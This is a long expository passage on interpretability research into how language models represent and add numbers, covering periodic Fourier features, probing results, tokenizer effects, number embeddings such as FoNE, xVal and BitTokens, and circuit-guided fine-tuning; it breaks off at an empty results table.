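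Models probably learn periodic representations of numbers because people prefer round numbers. If 40, 50 and 60 are more common than their neighbours, the counts peak at every tenth number, and this pattern consists of waves with periods of 10, 5, 3.33, 2.5 and 2. These include all four short periods that Tianyi Zhou and colleagues had found in GPT-2-XL. A model's number vectors could pick up the pattern just because common tokens get more training than rare ones. Zhou, Fu and colleagues had already argued in *FoNE* that number vectors mainly reflect how often the numbers occur in text.

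### How can there be a peak but no usable remainder?

If a model uses a number's last digit (its remainder after division by 10), that digit should be easy to read from the number's vector. The researchers tested this with linear probes, which compute a weighted sum of the vector's coordinates for each possible remainder and choose the remainder with the highest sum. They scored the probes on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. A score of 85 for the last digit corresponds to about 87 percent correct.

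They then proved that a peak is necessary for a good score but not sufficient. Suppose we sort the numbers into ten groups by their last digit and average the vectors in each group. The combined strength of the waves that repeat every ten numbers depends only on how far apart these ten averages are. If the averages are all the same, this strength is zero and the probe can't beat chance. (This holds for logistic regression, the type of probe they used, but not for every linear rule.) But the averages can differ while the groups still overlap, so the probe can score poorly even when there is a peak.

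A small example based on their proof shows how. Suppose that the vector for each number from 0 to 99 has only one coordinate, which equals the last digit plus a fixed step for every ten:

| Number | 3 | 4 | 13 | 14 | 93 | 94 | Average, ending in 3 | Average, ending in 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step of 0.05 | 3 | 4 | 3.05 | 4.05 | 3.45 | 4.45 | 3.225 | 4.225 |
| Step of 20 | 3 | 4 | 23 | 24 | 183 | 184 | 93 | 94 |

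The two averages differ by exactly 1 in both rows, so the waves are equally strong. With the small step, all the numbers ending in 3 lie between 3 and 3.45 and those ending in 4 between 4 and 4.45, so nine cuts along the line separate the ten digits. With the large step, the last digits run from 0 to 9 over and over. A linear probe can divide the line into at most ten stretches, one for each answer, so it gets at most 19 of the 100 numbers right. With 1,000 numbers the limit is 109, which is barely better than guessing.

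The last digit is still present in the second case, since 183 belongs to a number ending in 3. A network could recover it, but would need extra neurons. The theorem therefore concerns how easily a model can use the remainder, not whether the vector contains it.

### A transformer and an LSTM trained on the same text

The same gap appears in trained networks. The researchers trained several models, most with about 300 million parameters, on the same 10 billion tokens of web text with Llama 3's tokenizer. One was an LSTM, an older type of network that reads text one token at a time and updates a running memory. Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-2 are newer alternatives to the transformer. The researchers used two optimizers, the algorithms that adjust a model's weights: AdamW, a standard choice, and the newer Muon. These are the probe scores for the last digit:

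| Model | Muon | AdamW |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 85.4 | 72.1 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 77.8 | 69.7 |
| Mamba-2 | 76.7 | 80.1 |
| LSTM | – | about 0 |

The LSTM's waves at period 10 were stronger than the transformer's, but its vectors for numbers with the same last digit varied so much that the ten groups overlapped. A standard measure of how well groups separate was about a hundred times lower for the LSTM than for the transformer. The LSTM's peaks also closely resembled those in the raw counts, which suggests that its number vectors reflected little more than how common each number was.

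Reducing the LSTM from 12 layers to 4 made no difference. Adding residual connections, which give the LSTM a residual stream like a transformer's, raised the score to 39 for the last digit and 85 for odd and even. So the failure came from the architecture, but not from its lack of attention, because Mamba-2 does well without attention.

A low probe score can also understate what the vectors contain. The transformer trained with Muon scored 85.4 for the last digit but 63.5 for the remainder modulo 5, although the last digit determines that remainder. These scores correspond to accuracies of about 87 and 71 percent. The second probe has to group numbers ending in 2 with those ending in 7, which can be harder for a linear probe than telling all ten digits apart.

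### What can text teach a model about last digits?

To find out which patterns in the text produce usable features, Deqing Fu and colleagues trained the same transformer repeatedly, each time withholding some information:

| Change to training | What the model can no longer learn from | Score for the last digit |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 85.4 |
| At most 8 numbers visible together | Longer runs of numbers | 77.2 |
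| At most 2 numbers visible together | All but pairs of numbers | 53.0 |
| Only 1 number visible at a time | Any other number | 45.0 |
| Text cut into pieces of 64 tokens | Distant text | 72.0 |
| Pieces of 8 tokens | All but nearby words | 51.7 |
| Pieces of 2 tokens | All but one neighbouring token | 40.6 |
| Numbers swapped between documents | The link between a number and the words around it | 28.8 |
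| Numbers drawn at random | Everything except how common each number is | about 0 |

In the swapped version, each document kept its words but received a run of numbers from elsewhere, so the model could still learn which numbers tend to follow one another. In the last version, the researchers replaced every number token independently but kept the overall frequencies the same.

The peaks remained after every change. The last row shows most clearly that the two properties are separate, because frequencies alone produce the peaks but give the model no usable information about the last digit. The model needs context for that, and it can learn a fair amount from the words around a single number and more when it also sees other numbers.

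We can't tell from the table exactly how much each kind of context contributes, because the changes overlap. For example, the researchers isolated the numbers by stopping attention from crossing the midpoint between one number and the next, which also hid much of the surrounding text.

The researchers then trained two of these models further on six-digit and nine-digit addition. The model previously trained on ordinary text learned much faster than the one trained on random numbers. Usable features may explain the difference, but the second model also lacked everything else a model can learn about numbers from text.

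Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, offer a theory of how context can produce waves. Simple word-embedding methods compress a table of how often each pair of words occurs together, compared with chance. Suppose the value for two months depends only on how far apart they are, so that March and May have the same value as June and August. Each row of the table is then the row above it shifted by one place, and the main patterns in any such table are sine and cosine waves. The months' embeddings therefore form a circle. Years and other sequences that don't wrap around also produce waves, and the longest waves are the strongest.

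That theory alone doesn't explain the period of 10. If two numbers occur together less often the further apart they are, the waves get steadily weaker as they get shorter, with no peak at period 10. To produce that peak, numbers a multiple of ten apart would also have to be used in similar ways in the text, so that 40 resembles 50 more than it resembles 47. This seems likely, given how often people round, but it is an extra assumption.

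The theory does help explain why isolating the numbers only weakened the features. Karkada and colleagues removed every sentence that mentioned two months, and the months' representations still formed a circle. The use of many other words depends on the time of year, so a model can learn how the months are related from those words, even if no sentence mentions two months together.

### How three-digit tokens make sums wrap around

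Models can also learn periodic features directly from arithmetic. Deqing Fu and colleagues trained transformers from random weights on only addition, and the outcome depended on whether each number fitted into one token.

In the first experiment the numbers had up to nine digits, in tokens of three. Consider 250,600,700 + 130,500,400 = 381,101,100:

1. The last two tokens add up to 1,100. A token holds only three digits, so the answer's last token is 100, with 1 to carry.
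2. The middle tokens and the carry add up to 1,101, so the answer's middle token is 101, again with 1 to carry.
3. The first tokens and the carry add up to 381.

When the groups line up like this, every token of the answer is a sum modulo 1000. The tokens wrap around from 999 to 000, which a circle can represent but a straight line can't. The models also used the same vectors to read number tokens and to score possible answers, so learning to get these remainders right directly shaped those vectors. Waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10 fit a whole number of times into a cycle of 1000. With both optimizers, the models showed sharp peaks and nearly perfect probe scores for all three periods.

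In the second experiment, both numbers and their sum were below 1,000, so each was a single token and no sum wrapped around. A sum such as 300 + 400 = 700 holds modulo 1111 as well as modulo 1000, so the task gives no advantage to periods that divide 1,000. The models trained with Muon developed peaks at unrelated periods, and their probe scores stayed near chance. With AdamW, one run memorized its training sums and much later learned to solve new ones, but another run that differed only in its random seed never did.

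This helps explain why GPT-2-XL didn't develop short-period representations of numbers when Tianyi Zhou and colleagues trained it from random weights on sums with single-token answers.

The two experiments also differed in their data. Only about 500,000 pairs of numbers have a sum below 1,000, and each model saw all of them about 1,000 times. The researchers therefore trained models on the same kind of six-digit sums with two tokenizers. The model with three-digit tokens developed the usual peaks and usable remainders. The one with tokens of up to six digits, which made most numbers a single token, developed neither. This comparison is fairer, though with up to a million number tokens, the second model also saw each one far less often in training.

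### Base 15 and base 16

If the periods come from wrapping around at a power of ten, they should change with the number system. The researchers tested this with six-digit sums in three bases. In base 10, the probes recovered remainders modulo 2, 5 and 10 perfectly. In base 15, they did so modulo 3, 5 and 15. In base 16, the probes stayed at chance, and the peaks fell at seemingly arbitrary periods.

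One proposed explanation is that some bases let a model split the problem into smaller ones. In base 10, a digit's remainders modulo 2 and modulo 5 identify it. For example, 7 is the only digit that is odd and leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 5. In base 15, the remainders modulo 3 and modulo 5 do the same. This works only when the base is a product of two smaller numbers with no common factor, so it fails in base 16, where the digits 1 and 9 are both odd and both leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 8.

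The base 16 result shows that wrapping around isn't enough to produce features for these particular remainders, but it doesn't rule out addition on circles. The small networks that added modulo 113 had no factors to use either, since 113 is prime, and they still learned the Clock, with seemingly arbitrary frequencies such as 14 and 35. A base 16 model could also be using frequencies like these, and probes for simple remainders would miss them.

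### The tokenizer shapes the mechanism

Developers choose a tokenizer before training, so in these experiments an engineering decision determined what interpretability researchers would later find in the network. The lookahead study by Baeumel and colleagues supports this in pretrained models. Their probes could reliably read only the first digit of a sum in Mistral and Gemma but could read all three in Llama 3.

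*Modular Arithmetic* describes addition with three-digit tokens and addition with single-digit tokens as "fundamentally different arithmetic tasks". A model with three-digit tokens has to finish a three-digit sum in a single run, while one with single-digit tokens can leave the later digits for later runs. The answer's tokens therefore determine how much the model must calculate at once and whether the result wraps around. In 2026, Baeumel and colleagues trained small models and found that how well they learned depended mostly on how the answer was split into tokens, which fits this explanation.

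A circuit found in Llama 3 may therefore not exist in a model that writes numbers one digit at a time, even if both add equally well. But the evidence that tokenization produces the periodic features themselves comes from small models trained only on addition. In pretrained models, training on ordinary text can be enough to produce them. GPT-2 splits longer numbers into irregular pieces, yet a linear probe can recover the last digit almost perfectly from its vectors for single-token numbers.

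### How much do the earlier findings lose?

In a plain-language summary of *Convergent Evolution*, the researchers call the peaks "a weak diagnostic". They cite their own 2024 study and Nanda and colleagues' work on the Clock as examples of inferring a model's structure from its Fourier spectrum. That is a little harsh on both, because each also removed particular waves and showed that the model then made more mistakes. This is evidence that the model uses those waves, and it doesn't depend on the peaks.

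The large models also pass the stricter test. In eight pretrained models, from GPT-2 with 124 million parameters to DeepSeek-V3 with 671 billion, linear probes scored above 98 for remainders modulo 2, 5 and 10. Some models had also learned remainders unrelated to base 10, with scores of 99.8 modulo 3 for Llama-3-8B and 84.4 modulo 7 for DeepSeek-V3. The clearest cases of peaks without usable features are the LSTM and the deliberately altered training runs, not the models in which researchers had found circuits for addition.

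The researchers repeated the test on numbers of up to six digits in seven of the models, using the activation at each number's last token. The scores for remainders modulo 2, 5 and 10 stayed high, but that doesn't show that the models combined tokens, because the last digit determines these remainders and is always in the last token. The remainder modulo 7 depends on the whole number, and the probes predicted it no better than chance.

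The criticism matters more for claims based on comparing spectra. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) found that models from three families shared the same 63 strongest frequencies in their number vectors. The agreement was lower for randomly chosen other tokens. But how often a number appears in text varies periodically, which isn't true of other tokens, so this comparison can't rule out that the models all inherited the same pattern from those counts.

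Their probes provide better evidence than raw counts alone. In most tests, the probes recovered a number's exact value from a model's activations more than 90 percent of the time, in ordinary sentences and for numbers that weren't in the probes' training data.

OLMo 2 32B, an open model, appears to be an exception. It got only 0.05 percent of additions wrong, yet *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues, 2025) found little sign of waves in its number vectors. Štefánik and colleagues later called the waves almost universal, but hardware limits led them to exclude models with more than 30 billion parameters, including this one. OLMo 2 32B might build periodic features in its later layers or add in some other way, but it apparently doesn't need obvious waves in its input vectors to add very well.

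In a smaller Llama model, though, the waves seem to help with addition. Kadlčík and colleagues found four number tokens, 0, 4, 977 and 999, whose vectors their probe couldn't decode. When they adjusted these vectors to fit the pattern of the other number vectors, the error rate on additions involving those tokens fell from 17.6 to 13.0 percent. They describe the experiment as anecdotal in scale.

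The closest thing to a reply to *Convergent Evolution* came in May 2026, when Feucht and colleagues cited it in their study of months and sums in Llama-3.1-8B. They didn't dispute its warning, but tested whether Llama used its periodic features. Besides ablating all 28 addition neurons, they tried switching off only the two that distinguish odd from even sums. In questions about months, this moved probability from the right month to the months on either side of it. Llama evidently uses its period-2 feature to rule out the nearest wrong answers, which a peak in its number vectors could not have shown.

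## Did the Fourier finding lead to a better number embedding?

If language models add with periodic features, an engineer could build such features into the number vectors instead of waiting for a model to learn them from text. Tianyi Zhou and colleagues came close to this in their 2024 study, *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, when they gave GPT-2-small the number vectors of a pretrained model. In February 2025 they went further with Fourier Number Embedding (FoNE), which calculates every number's vector from a formula. Four of FoNE's five authors wrote the 2024 study, and they name its finding as their inspiration. No fix covered earlier is linked as directly to a finding about how pretrained models add.

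### A circle for each digit

FoNE uses one period for each digit: 1, 10, 100 and so on, starting lower if the numbers have more decimal places. For each period T it stores cos(2πx/T) and sin(2πx/T), the coordinates of a point on a circle. The angle of that point gives the remainder of x after division by T. With one decimal place, 41.7 becomes three points, or six coordinates:

| Period | Remainder | Angle | Cosine | Sine | Digit |
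|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 252° | −0.31 | −0.95 | 7 (tenths) |
| 10 | 1.7 | 61.2° | 0.48 | 0.88 | 1 (units) |
| 100 | 41.7 | 150.1° | −0.87 | 0.50 | 4 (tens) |

In principle the circle with period 100 is enough, since the remainder it gives is the number itself. But 41.7 and 41.8 are only 0.36 degrees apart on that circle, so a model could easily confuse them. On the circle with period 1 they are 36 degrees apart.

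Before the model reads a text, a program replaces every number in it with the same number token. FoNE then adds the number's coordinates to that token's vector. When the model predicts the number token, the program reads the digits from the final activation, where each digit has its own pair of entries. It compares each pair with ten points spaced evenly around a circle, one for each digit from 0 to 9, and picks the closest. A long number therefore takes only one run of the network.

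The output format differs slightly from the input format. On the units circle, 41.7 lies at 61.2 degrees, which is closer to the point for 2 (72 degrees) than to the point for 1 (36 degrees). If the model passed its input through unchanged, the program would read 42.7, so the model has to learn to rotate each point back by the angle that the lower digits add.

### Why periods 2 and 5 were not enough

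Zhou and colleagues point out that the short periods in pretrained models, 2, 5 and 10, don't distinguish 1 from 11. Pretrained models also have long periods that represent a number's rough size, but FoNE was meant to be exact, so its designers added periods of 100, 1,000 and so on. They left out 2 and 5 because a number's remainder when divided by 10 already determines its remainders when divided by 2 and 5.

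An ablation supported both decisions. Zhou and colleagues trained models with different sets of base periods and measured the percentage of correct answers:

| Task | 2, 5 and 10 | 10 only | 5 only | 7 only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decimal addition | 100 | 100 | 1.52 | 3.64 |
| Whole-number addition | 100 | 100 | 1.55 | 0.02 |
| Subtraction | 100 | 100 | 4.64 | 0.24 |
| Multiplication | 99.99 | 99.95 | 3.67 | 1.91 |

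With only period 5, the model couldn't tell 2 from 7. One of its answers was 934.03 instead of 934.585, and each wrong digit was off by 5.

Bases other than 10 can also work. In another test, circles based on 11 gave 99.99 percent accuracy on addition and subtraction, and did much worse than circles based on 10 only on multiplication (79 against 99 percent). FoNE mainly took from the 2024 finding the idea of using several circles, not the particular set of periods that pretrained models had learned.

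### xVal, an earlier design with one token per number

*xVal* (Golkar, Pettee and colleagues, 2023) gave each number a single token before FoNE did. It multiplies one learned vector, shared by all numbers, by each number's value, so the vector for 6 points in the same direction as the vector for 3 but is twice as long. A separate output layer produces the predicted value directly.

xVal was designed for scientific data, in which quantities often change smoothly, and its paper does not cite interpretability as a motive. With xVal, the model's input changes gradually as a number changes, instead of jumping from one number to the next as it does with ordinary tokens. In a temperature-forecasting test, xVal had a lower error than four text-based encodings and took less than half as long to train as the best of them.

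xVal has the helix's straight line but none of its circles. It represents a number's size well enough for forecasting but not precisely enough for exact sums. It also stores the value in the vector's length, which the model's normalization steps rescale. FoNE avoids this problem because it encodes numbers as angles, and rescaling a point's two coordinates by the same factor doesn't change its angle.

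### How well does FoNE work?

Zhou and colleagues compared FoNE with xVal, single-digit tokens and Llama 3's tokens of up to three digits. They trained each model from random weights on one kind of problem. These are the percentages of correct answers:

| Encoding | Decimal addition | Subtraction | Multiplication |
|---|---|---|---|
| FoNE | 100 | 100 | 98.56 |
| Single digits | 99.85 | 99.71 | 81.21 |
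| Llama 3 tokens | 97.94 | 91.66 | 8.05 |
| xVal | 0.44 | 3.41 | 0 |

The decimal sums had six-digit numbers with three digits after the point. On this task, a FoNE model with 38 million parameters needed 6,400 training examples to reach 99 percent accuracy. The models with single-digit or Llama 3 tokens needed 409,600, or 64 times as many. FoNE was also the only method to get every answer right on test sets of 100,000 or more problems, which it did for addition, subtraction and three-digit multiplication.

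The 38-million-parameter model also beat Llama-3.2-1B, a pretrained model about 30 times larger that the researchers had fine-tuned on the same problems. With FoNE, the small model needed only 3,200 examples to overtake Llama on decimal addition. But the small model only had to learn arithmetic, while Llama also had to keep its ordinary tokens and its knowledge of language.

The comparison with single digits is fairer. Given plenty of data, single digits were almost as accurate as FoNE on addition and subtraction, so FoNE's main advantage there is that it needs fewer examples and less time. One pass through the decimal addition data took 3 minutes 18 seconds with FoNE and 11 minutes 48 seconds with single digits. FoNE was also much more accurate on multiplication.

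It is less clear how much of this comes from the circles. Zhou and colleagues also tried storing the digits as plain values, so that 567 became the list 5, 6, 7. That version reached 99.3 percent accuracy on decimal addition after 100 passes through the data, while FoNE did better after six. They say the plain values did worse because normalization makes numbers such as 888 and 999 look almost identical. But the training method also differed, since the plain version trained the model to minimize numerical error and FoNE trained it to choose among ten possible digits. A better test of the circles would replace them with ten on-off entries per digit and keep FoNE's training method.

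### Longer numbers and ordinary text

Standard computer arithmetic keeps only about 15 digits, so the FoNE formula loses precision beyond that. Zhou and colleagues split longer numbers into groups of five digits, encoded each group separately and put the results side by side in one vector. An eight-layer model averaged 97.42 percent accuracy on sums of numbers with up to 60 digits, calculating each answer in a single run. Splitting the numbers brings back part of the carrying problem, because the circles for one group contain no information about a carry from the next.

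The training data for the 60-digit result contained numbers of up to 60 digits, so the result doesn't show length generalization. To test length generalization, the researchers combined FoNE with Abacus embeddings. Each digit again had its own token, but they replaced its learned vector with a FoNE vector. They trained the models on numbers of up to 10 digits and tested them on numbers of up to 50. The combination did better than Abacus embeddings alone in all three pairs of runs.

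They also added a simplified version of FoNE to a pretrained Llama model with about a billion parameters. The model kept its ordinary tokens, and a learned layer converted each number token's FoNE vector into a form that the model could use. The researchers then trained this version and an unmodified one on 15 billion tokens of mathematical web text:

| Test | Unmodified (%) | With FoNE (%) |
|---|---|---|
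| Four-digit addition | 51.35 | 59.00 |
| Five-digit addition | 29.40 | 35.75 |
| Four-digit subtraction | 29.60 | 39.90 |
| Five-digit subtraction | 24.95 | 33.95 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 38.10 | 38.21 |

This is the best evidence that FoNE could help a real language model, because both versions had the same further training and general knowledge didn't get worse. But the gains are modest, and the simplified version loses the benefit of using one token per number.

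The researchers also trained models of 117 million parameters on ordinary web text, each with a different encoding for numbers. The FoNE model was the best at predicting the words in passages that contained numbers. Its perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token, was 46.9, compared with 55.9 for the single-digit model and 67.4 for the BPE model.

### Addition is easy on circles, but multiplication is hard

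Kreitner, Hager and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings*, argued that circles are a poor basis for a general number encoding. They listed nine requirements for such an encoding, including that it give every value exactly one code, cover a wide range of sizes, and survive normalization and low-precision arithmetic. In their analysis, FoNE meets eight but fails the requirement that a network be able to learn all the main arithmetic operations from the encoding.

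Addition itself is no problem, because a network can add angles as in the Clock algorithm. For 41.7 + 8.6, this gives:

| Period | Angle for 41.7 | Angle for 8.6 | Sum, less any full turn | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 252° | 216° | 108° | 0.3 |
| 10 | 61.2° | 309.6° | 10.8° | 0.3 |
| 100 | 150.12° | 30.96° | 181.08° | 50.3 |

Every circle ends up with the correct remainder of 50.3 without using any of the others, so this step needs no carrying. Kreitner and colleagues write each point as a complex number, e^(2πix/T). Multiplying two such numbers adds their angles, so the encoding of a sum is the component-wise product of the two encodings:

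F(x + y) = F(x) ⊙ F(y)

Multiplying the original numbers has no such shortcut. For example, 23 × 47 = 1081. On the circle with period 100, 23 lies at 82.8 degrees. Multiplying by 47 means turning 82.8 degrees 47 times, which comes to 3,891.6 degrees, or ten full turns plus 291.6 degrees. That is the position of 81, the last two digits of 1081.

But the network has to distinguish 47 turns from 46 or 48, because an error of one turn moves the answer by 82.8 degrees. On the circle with period 100, consecutive numbers are only 3.6 degrees apart. If the network can't measure the angle that precisely, it also needs the circle with period 10, and longer numbers require still more circles.

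Kreitner and colleagues turned this into a lower bound. If each component can reliably represent P states, and the encoding covers N numbers, then the network needs at least log N / log P components from each number to calculate one component of the product. With 100 states and ten billion numbers, the minimum is five components. For whole numbers, the bound doesn't hold for every circle, because the last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the factors. The bound describes the difficulty better for higher digits and for decimals.

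They also argue that the network has to multiply in four stages. It recovers the digits from the circles, multiplies them in pairs and adds up the products for each column, carries, and converts the result back into circles. A network can still learn to do this, and one using FoNE multiplied three-digit numbers perfectly, but the computation needed should increase as the numbers get longer.

An obvious way to make multiplication easier is to put the logarithm of each number on the circles. Multiplying two numbers adds their logarithms, so multiplication would become as easy as addition is now, but addition would become hard. Kreitner and colleagues tried and failed to build a model that could switch between the two encodings.

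### Storing numbers as bits

Their alternative, BitTokens, uses the 64-bit format in which computers normally store decimals. For example, 41.75 in binary is 101001.11, or 1.0100111 × 2⁵. The format has three parts:

- **Sign:** one bit, which is 0 because the number is positive.
- **Exponent:** 11 bits, which hold 5 + 1023 = 1028. (The format adds 1023 so that it can also store negative exponents.)
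- **Significand:** 52 bits, which hold the digits after the binary point, here 0100111 followed by zeros.

Each bit becomes one entry in the number's vector, with a value of −1 or 1. The vector also contains the bits of the number's reciprocal, so that the model can divide by multiplying. To write a number, the model predicts all 64 bits at once.

Multiplication in this format still requires the network to combine many bits and carry. But the bits are directly available, so the network can skip decoding and re-encoding. Each step is also simpler, because the product of two bits is 1 only if both are 1. However, addition is harder with BitTokens than with FoNE, because the network has to line up the two significands and handle carries.

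Numbers close in value can also have very different bits. If the correct answer is 7 (0111), answering 8 (1000) gets all four bits wrong, while answering 3 (0011) gets only one wrong. Kreitner and colleagues acknowledge that this breaks their smoothness requirement, but they found that models could learn to cope with it.

### BitTokens against FoNE

Kreitner and colleagues compared the encodings in models with 117 million parameters, each trained on ordinary text and six numerical tasks together. The numbers had up to about 15 significant digits and ranged in size from 10⁻¹⁴ to 10¹⁵. These are the percentages of exactly correct answers:

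| Encoding | Addition | Multiplication | Division | Sorting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BitTokens | 97.7 | 97.8 | 98.2 | 99.8 |
| Single digits | 96.2 | 78.4 | 51.4 | 95.5 |
| Subword tokens | 92.6 | 29.0 | 37.9 | 92.7 |
| FoNE | 76.7 | 16.4 | 13.6 | 57.4 |
| xVal | 0.2 | 3.0 | 1.3 | 0.0 |

The argument about multiplication fits FoNE's poor results on multiplication and division, but it can't explain why FoNE also did worst of the four precise encodings on addition, which its circles suit best, and on sorting, which involves no multiplication.

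The range of numbers is a more likely cause. Zhou and colleagues reached perfect accuracy with six-digit numbers, which need only a few circles, while Kreitner and colleagues used 49 circles. FoNE also needs a separate token for a minus sign. Learning several tasks at once doesn't seem to be the main problem, because a FoNE model trained only on addition scored 0.851 on a scale with partial credit, against 1.000 for single digits.

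The BitTokens results depend on the order of the training problems as well as the encoding. Kreitner and colleagues gave their models easy problems before hard ones. Without this ordering, the partial-credit score for multiplication fell from 0.991 to 0.385 with BitTokens and from 0.893 to 0.484 with single digits, so BitTokens lost its lead. FoNE's score hardly changed. BitTokens also needs the reciprocal for division. A model trained only on division scored 0.995 with it and 0.351 without it.

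Each group found that its own encoding worked best, under conditions it had chosen. The two sets of results are compatible if FoNE learns quickly on short numbers and simple operations but scales badly to a wide range. The ICLR version of FoNE, dated April 2026, doesn't cite BitTokens or address the argument about multiplication.

In an ablation, Kreitner and colleagues used base 10 instead of base 2 in their own encoding, and the multiplication score fell from 0.992 to 0.526. Pretrained models pick up their base-10 features from text, so the fact that they learn these features is no evidence that copying them is best for calculating. Kreitner and colleagues took their design from computer hardware. Mechanism research influenced it at most indirectly, through FoNE, whose weaknesses they analyzed in detail.

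### Other encodings from 2026

Hwang, Bae and Lee (2026), in *Prime Fourier Embeddings*, also criticized FoNE's use of base 10, but for a different reason. Since 10 = 2 × 5, a circle with period 10 mixes the remainders for 2 and 5, and a network that needs only one of them has to separate them. Their encoding instead uses circles for the primes from 3 to 59 and their powers.

This suits modular addition. To compute 13 + 15 modulo 21, a network needs only the remainders when the sum, 28, is divided by 3 and 7. These are 1 and 0, and the only number from 0 to 20 with those remainders is 7, the answer. When Hwang and colleagues removed the circles for a prime that mattered, accuracy dropped by 60 to 92 percentage points in most tests, while removing the others did little harm. After they scrambled the assignment of circles to primes, the network spread the information over all the circles.

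The experiments, which used one random seed, are good evidence that a designer can control where a network gets its information. They covered only modular addition, so they provide little evidence about ordinary sums. Hwang and colleagues base their design on number theory and discuss FoNE as earlier work, so any influence from the 2024 finding is indirect, as with BitTokens.

Dutulescu and colleagues kept the ordinary digit tokens but put an extra token before each number. A small network calculates this token's vector from the number's value. The researchers argue that a model can hardly learn from text how 153 differs from 154, because many numbers are too rare. Probing studies suggest that large pretrained models learn such differences quite well, but Dutulescu and colleagues used a small GPT-2 model trained from scratch on numerical tasks. When the model writes a number, there is no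 value yet to calculate the vector from, so it first predicts the extra token's vector and then uses that prediction to write the digits.

Across the tasks, the share of exactly correct answers rose from 68.7 to 72.4 percent. Addition improved only from 66.0 to 68.2 percent, while fraction division rose from 46.4 to 64.6. On multiplication the method reached 36.7 percent, up from 24.5, but NumeroLogic, which writes the number of digits before each number, reached 54.5. Training runs the network twice per example instead of once. Dutulescu and colleagues cite no interpretability research.

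The encoder in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* is much closer to FoNE. It has circles with periods from 0.001 to a trillion, each ten times the last. Unlike FoNE, it also adds the logarithm of the number's size and a separate vector for the sign. The combination of periodic features with a measure of size resembles what researchers have found in pretrained models. The paper credits "Fourier-style number representations" as the inspiration, but that phrase could refer to FoNE as easily as to those findings.

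### Would FoNE have appeared anyway?

FoNE passes the first three tests of influence. The finding came out eight months before the method, and the FoNE paper cites it and names it as the inspiration. This account is more credible than most because the same people did both studies. The later warning in *Convergent Evolution* against reading too much into Fourier peaks doesn't matter much for FoNE, which puts the circles into the number vectors by design and so could work even if pretrained models used theirs differently.

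It is harder to judge whether the embedding would have been invented without the Fourier finding, because its main ingredients already existed. xVal used one token per number in 2023. The original transformer of 2017 encoded positions with sines and cosines, as Zhou and colleagues acknowledge, and by 2020 computer-vision researchers had found that networks capture fine detail better when they receive coordinates in this form. xVal's temperature data also used sines and cosines to represent longitude, time of day and time of year.

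Others had applied the idea to numbers too. *On Embeddings for Numerical Features in Tabular Deep Learning* (2022) tested the features from computer vision on tables of data. They didn't improve a simple network's results overall, apparently because the method mixed the columns together from the start. The closest precedent is a system for attacking cryptography that Stevens and colleagues described in February 2024, four months before the study of Fourier features in pretrained models. According to Hwang and colleagues, the system represented each whole number as a point on a single circle, with the modulus as the period.

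Engineers can still reach such a design without interpretability. *Tokenizing Numerical and Embedding Features for LLM RecSys* (2026) describes a recommendation system that encodes product prices as sines and cosines at several frequencies and passes them to a language model. The paper credits the idea to two papers from 2020, including the computer-vision paper on which the 2022 study based its features.

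The remaining step was to use one circle per decimal place and read the answer back digit by digit. Someone could have worked that out from the decimal system alone, and with so many related designs around, someone probably would have within a few years. The 2024 finding contributed much more by prompting this group to do it in 2025 than by making the idea possible.

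## Has circuit analysis led to better training or repairs?

FoNE uses a general finding about pretrained models to represent numbers in a new way. Interpretability can also be applied more directly, by examining a particular model, finding the parts that matter for a task, and changing its training or weights accordingly. Several groups have done this since 2024, and most report better results on mathematics. But these gains may not be due to the circuit analysis. To check, they can be compared with gains from the same kind of change made without the analysis, such as training randomly chosen components or relying only on the model's wrong answers.

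### Training only the heads that read the numbers

In *Interpreting and Improving Large Language Models in Arithmetic Calculation*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2024) looked for the components that LLaMA2-7B uses to calculate. They paired sentences such as "42 plus 34 is equal to" with versions that ask for no calculation, such as "42 nothing 34 is equal to". They then patched one attention head at a time from the second kind of sentence into the first and measured how far the score of the right answer fell.

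Fewer than 5 percent of the heads had a marked effect, most of them in layers 12 to 17. These heads attend to the numbers and the operator, and the later MLPs produce the answer, much as Stolfo and colleagues had found a year earlier. Knocking out the key heads cut accuracy by around 70 percent, while knocking out random heads changed it by about 2 percent at most.

The researchers then fine-tuned only the 32 most important of the model's 1,024 heads on the training data from four sets of mathematical problems. They compared this with fine-tuning every weight. These are the percentages of correct answers:

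| Test | Original model | All weights tuned | 32 heads tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 14.6 | 24.6 | 27.4 |
| AddSub | 30.5 | 53.7 | 50.6 |
| SingleEq | 65.4 | 68.2 | 69.7 |
| SVAMP | 34.7 | 50.3 | 55.8 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 46.0 | 40.5 | 46.4 |
| CSQA (question answering) | 59.8 | 54.0 | 59.6 |

Tuning the 32 heads did about as well on mathematics, was more than three times as fast, and avoided the loss of five or six points on the general tests. LLaMA2-13B showed the same pattern.

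However, Zhang and colleagues used random heads only in the knockout test and did not fine-tune them. Training only about 1 percent of a model's weights may protect its general abilities no matter which weights are chosen, so we can't tell how much the choice of heads contributed.

Full fine-tuning also looks like a weak baseline. Tuning the 32 heads and all the MLP layers, 4.4 billion weights in total, raised GSM8K to 29.2 and lowered MMLU only to 43.9. Both scores are better than those from tuning the whole model. Full fine-tuning used the same settings as the selective version, and those settings may have suited it badly.

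### Do random layers work as well?

In *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested a related method and included the missing control. Their method builds on LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute and memory by freezing the model's weights and learning a small correction for each layer. The correction's "rank" limits how complex it can be.

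They fine-tuned Pythia-1.4B on mathematical tasks and compared its circuits before and after. The connections between components changed two to three times as much as the set of components did. The researchers therefore designed a version of LoRA that gives a higher rank to the five layers whose connections had changed most. As a control, they gave the higher rank to five random layers. These are the percentages of correct answers, averaged over five runs:

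| Task | Ordinary LoRA | Higher rank in random layers | Higher rank in circuit layers |
|---|---|---|---|
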